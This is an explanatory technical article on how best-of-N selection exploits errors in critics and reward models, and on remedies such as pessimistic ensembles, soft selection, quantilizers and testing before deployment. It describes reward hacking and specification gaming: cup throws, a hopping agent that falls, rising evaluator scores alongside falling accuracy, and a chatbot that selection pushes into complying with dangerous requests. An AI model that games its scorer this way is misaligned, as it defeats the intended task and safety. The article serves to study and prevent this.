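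Disagreement is the sample standard deviation of the three scores. The throw has the highest average score but always fails, while a random choice among the five candidates would succeed half the time.

### Lowering uncertain scores

Pessimistic selection marks down candidates whose scores may be badly wrong. It usually ranks them by one of two quantities:

- the lowest of the critics' scores
- the average score − k × disagreement

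*GEM* (2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, also takes the lowest score when it calculates values and advantages during training. With k = 0.5, both rules pick B in the example. B's lowest score is 0.66 and its penalised average is 0.67, compared with 0.50 and 0.625 for the throw. The robot now succeeds 65% of the time, but it passes over C, the best candidate, because the critics disagree about it too. If k is below about 0.3, the penalty is too small and the throw still has the highest penalised average.

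Some systems average value estimates before taking the minimum. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a critic made of three networks, each with two outputs trained on the same targets. The system averages each output across the three networks, then takes the lower of the two averages. Averaging reduces errors caused by the random starting point of each network's training. The gap between the two outputs tends to widen where patient records are sparse, though the study treats this gap only as a rough guide.

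These rules rely on critics disagreeing where they are wrong. If critics 1 and 3 had also given the throw 1.00, the disagreement would be zero, and both rules would pick it no matter how large k was. The penalty also doesn't change the choice if the critics disagree equally about every candidate, because it lowers every average by the same amount.

Adding critics therefore helps only with errors they don't share. Suppose each of M critics has error variance B, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average score then has error variance

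B × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

In the earlier Gaussian example with 16 candidates, choosing with one critic gave a true gain of 1.25. Ten critics with independent errors would raise it to 1.68, close to the 1.77 of a perfect critic. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.8, ten critics would raise it only to 1.31.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with several reward models. If the models are unbiased, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, but errors they share remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that some shared errors are harmless, because overrating every answer to a prompt equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The harmful ones affect only some answers, and disagreement among the judges does not reveal them.

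In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models worked better than single ones. Groups whose members had separate pretraining did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their errors were less alike, but some failures remained because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined scores of several evaluators at first became more accurate at school mathematics. Its accuracy later fell while the combined score kept rising, much as happened with a single evaluator.

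The critics in Kim and colleagues' MolmoAct2 test were pessimistic in this way, yet the success rate still collapsed. Each critic's ten networks learned from the same recorded attempts, so they may well have overrated the same candidates.

Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is can expose errors that disagreement between critics misses. Yu and colleagues do this with random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce a fixed network's outputs on typical answers. The trained network matches the fixed one less closely on unusual answers, so the mismatch can serve as a penalty. If the robot's data contained no throws, this penalty would lower E's score even if all three critics had given it 1.00. It would also lower C's score if sliding were rare in the data.

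### Fewer candidates and softer choices

Another approach leaves the scores alone and relies on them less. The simplest way is to generate fewer candidates. Suppose the robot's policy proposes a throw 2% of the time and each of the other four movements 24.5% of the time, and the robot executes the proposal with the highest average score:

| N | Robot throws the cup | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 61% |
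| 2 | 4% | 67% |
| 4 | 8% | 69% |
| 8 | 15% | 67% |
| 16 | 28% | 58% |
| 64 | 73% | 22% |

The winner's score rises with every row of the table, so engineers have to measure real outcomes to find the best N. Any single N is also a compromise, because the best N may differ between situations.

Soft best-of-N keeps the pool but chooses from it at random, picking candidate i with probability

exp(score_i / T) / (sum of exp(score_j / T) over the pool)

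A temperature T near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high T gives a random choice. With T = 0.1, the robot picks the throw from the original five candidates 42% of the time and succeeds 41% of the time, whereas best-of-N always fails. But if the pool contains only A to D, soft selection succeeds 70% of the time and best-of-N 80%. At this temperature, soft selection does better overall only if at least a fifth of pools contain a throw.

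*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to tune N or T using a sample of outputs with both scores and true rewards. For soft selection, the best temperature is the one at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs the program chooses. In the pool of five cup movements, the correlation is already negative under random choice, so no temperature does better than random choice, which succeeds 50% of the time.

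Khalaf and colleagues' method relies on a theorem that, as selection becomes stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, at a peak or a trough. They assume that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which engineers can arrange by replacing each score with its percentile. They state the result for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it needs a further condition.

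Suppose answers are correct only if their scores fall between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then succeeds 30% of the time with one candidate, 39% with two, 3% with 20 and 63% with 1,000, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds if true quality, plotted against score, has at most one turning point. Engineers can't assume this, so they should test a wide range of N instead of stopping at the first peak.

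In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with a tuned temperature gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. In a more realistic test with small trained reward models, tuning the temperature recovered the peak in true reward. When a model's scores consistently conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored them.

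They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt. Yu and colleagues found that their unfamiliarity penalty protected accuracy better than either soft selection or best-of-Poisson as N grew. Combining the penalty with either method gave about the same stability as using the penalty alone.

### Quantilizers

Soft selection offers little protection against an absurdly high score. If a robot's critic gave one throw a score of 100, the robot would choose that throw almost every time. A quantilizer avoids this by using only the order of the scores. It draws at random from the top fraction q of what the policy would produce, so a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%.

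Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea for cases where a stated goal leaves out something important. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction q of the policy's outputs, makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the policy. The average of any harm that is never negative can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/q. For example, if the critic never underrates an output and overrates the policy's outputs by 0.02 on average, it overrates the outputs chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer by at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 on average.

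Best-of-N also limits how much more likely an output can become, to N times rather than 1/q times, but it performs less well under the same limit. In the cup example, the top 25% of the policy's proposals consists of all the throws (2% of all proposals) and most of the slides (23% of all proposals). A 0.25-quantilizer would throw the cup 8% of the time and slide it 92% of the time, for a success rate of 74%. Best-of-4 has the same fourfold limit, but it succeeds only 69% of the time because some sets of four contain no slide.

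Taylor proved that this advantage is general. If designers know only a possible harm's average under the policy, no other rule gives a better guarantee. A commenter in *explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, considers this theorem the important part of the work and recommends best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good, a view the cup example broadly supports.

In practice, a program has to estimate the top fraction from samples. If it generates N candidates and picks one of the best K at random, no output becomes more than N/K times as likely. With the original five candidates and K = 2, the robot would choose between the throw and the slide and succeed 40% of the time.

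A larger q reduces the benefit of a good critic, while a smaller q can amplify the policy's existing flaws. At q = 0.02 or below, the robot always throws the cup. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a program draws from the top eighth at each of two steps, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely. If it instead ranks whole two-step plans and draws from the top eighth of those, a pair can become at most 8 times as likely.

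The proof also requires a cap on how much the critic can underrate an output. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that without this cap, large hidden benefits in some of the policy's outputs could offset terrible hidden harms in others, so a harmless average would no longer imply that the harms are small. Only plain imitation would then have a guarantee.

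Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, training them to imitate the top-scoring human attempts. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so a program maximising this reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks, but beat ordinary imitation only on the hopping task. On pinball, the only task whose rewards met the conditions of the guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. A lack of data may partly explain this, since the top 1% of recordings contained about four games of pinball, compared with 38 hopping attempts.

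### When best-of-N must degrade

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a program can guarantee if its scores are accurate on average. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the scores over the policy's ordinary answers to one prompt. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error over the *chosen* answers is at most Nε². Their average error is therefore at most

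√N × ε

On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 for 4 candidates, 0.2 for 16 and 0.5 for 100. Most scorers will do better than this worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N comes close to it.

A small N has the opposite problem, because the pool may contain no good answer. How many candidates the program needs depends on the policy's coverage of good answers:

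C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

Here π* is a better policy that the program tries to match. If π* always gives an answer that π writes 1% of the time, C is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N with the ideal N can guarantee a loss of at most about (Cε²)^(1/3) compared with π*. No method can guarantee a loss below about √(Cε²). If Cε² is 0.0001, these limits are roughly 0.046 and 0.01.

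Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the lower figure. It doesn't measure disagreement between critics. Instead, it limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer, by aiming to return each answer y with probability

π(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

The setting β controls caution. The cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the program estimates it from N sampled answers. The program then goes through the samples in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor above, and returns the first one it accepts.

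That factor can't exceed (highest possible score − λ)/β, so generating more candidates doesn't give an overrated answer more influence. In the cup example with β = 0.05, the ideal version of this pessimistic rule throws the cup about 6% of the time and succeeds about 69% of the time. The rule's success rate stays at about 69% however many candidates the robot generates. Best-of-4 does equally well, but best-of-64 succeeds only 22% of the time.

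For any fixed β, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large N. Performance may still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on C and ε, which engineers rarely know, so they have to tune β.

The researchers tested the rule on grade-school math with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and a budget of 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

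| External reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule prevented the harm done by the weakest scorer but did not improve results with the two strongest. The comparison slightly favours the rule because the researchers used the best β they found for each case. They expect larger benefits on tasks graded more finely than right or wrong, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

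### Do the results apply to a policy's own critic?

Khalaf et al. and Huang et al. both used external reward models in their experiments, but their proofs are more general because they concern the scores rather than the network that produced them. Huang et al. explicitly allow a scorer derived from the policy itself. A critic fitted to the policy's returns has an advantage, because its training reduces squared error on the policy's own outputs and the guarantee requires a small ε.

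However, a leftover critic may not meet that condition. If it learned from recordings or from earlier versions of the policy, its errors on the current candidates could be much larger than in training. The guarantee also depends on the error in each situation, which can be large even when the average error is small.

Both sets of proofs also cover only a single choice, so they apply fairly directly to a program that reranks finished answers but give no guarantee for a robot whose small errors add up over many choices.

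### Checking the winner independently

A policy can use one critic to choose a candidate and another, with different errors, to estimate its value, as in double Q-learning. The throw scores highest under critic 2, at 1.00, but only 0.50 under critic 3. If the robot acted only on candidates that critic 3 scored at 0.60 or more, it would reject the throw and could fall back on an ordinary placement. When measuring results, the sepsis study likewise estimates patient outcomes with models separate from the critic that selects treatments.

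An outside judge or a real test gives stronger protection but usually takes more resources, so engineers may reserve it for a few finalists. In the cup example, the throw, the slide and the slow placement have the three highest averages. If each were simulated 20 times, the throw would fail every time, and the slide would usually do better than the slow placement. The winner's test result would be slightly too high on average, because the optimizer's curse applies to noisy tests too. Running a fresh set of attempts with only the winner would correct this.

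The critic's scores still determine which candidates reach the test. If the robot generated 256 proposals, then about 89% of the time all three finalists would be throws, and the test could only reject them. Using fewer proposals, or adding a few randomly chosen finalists, makes it more likely that a good candidate reaches the test.

### Testing before deployment

A useful test has to show whether selection helps and, if it doesn't, where the fault lies. Engineers can build one from four comparisons:

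1. **Random choice from the same pool.** The program generates its N candidates as usual and executes one at random. As in the eggplant test, this separates the effect of the critic's scores from the effect of generating extra candidates.
2. **Ranking within one situation.** Testers restore the same starting point, try every candidate, and compare the critic's top choice with the best and the average one. Good results on the critic's training task are no substitute, as the contrastive critics showed.
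3. **True outcomes at every N.** Testers record success as well as the critic's score for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more candidates, because the score will rise even when success falls.
4. **Safety of the complete system.** Testers look for dangerous behaviour while the selector is running, with the same N and settings that users will get.

Measuring a gain precisely takes many attempts. With 500 attempts per method and success rates near 75%, the standard error of the difference is almost three percentage points. Starting both methods from identical conditions usually reduces this noise. Kim and colleagues did this on their physical robot, where their guidance method succeeded in 17 attempts that the plain policy failed and failed in 4 that the plain policy completed. They also tested each task with a guidance strength chosen using only the other tasks. Tuning N the same way would avoid inflating its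 measured performance.

Hariri and colleagues recommend evaluating the model, prompt, sampling settings, scorer, selection rule and stopping rule as one system. They keep these results separate from comparisons of selection rules on a fixed pool of answers, which show how well each rule chooses but not how the whole system behaves.

Safety tests of the policy alone can be seriously misleading. If 30,000 test answers contain no dangerous output, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Choosing among 16 candidates can multiply that rate by up to 16, to 1 in 625. Common failures can increase even more in absolute terms. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, but its critic learned mainly from ratings of helpfulness and scores compliance above refusal. With 16 candidates, the chatbot will comply 56% of the time, although neither its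 policy nor its critic has changed since the safety test.
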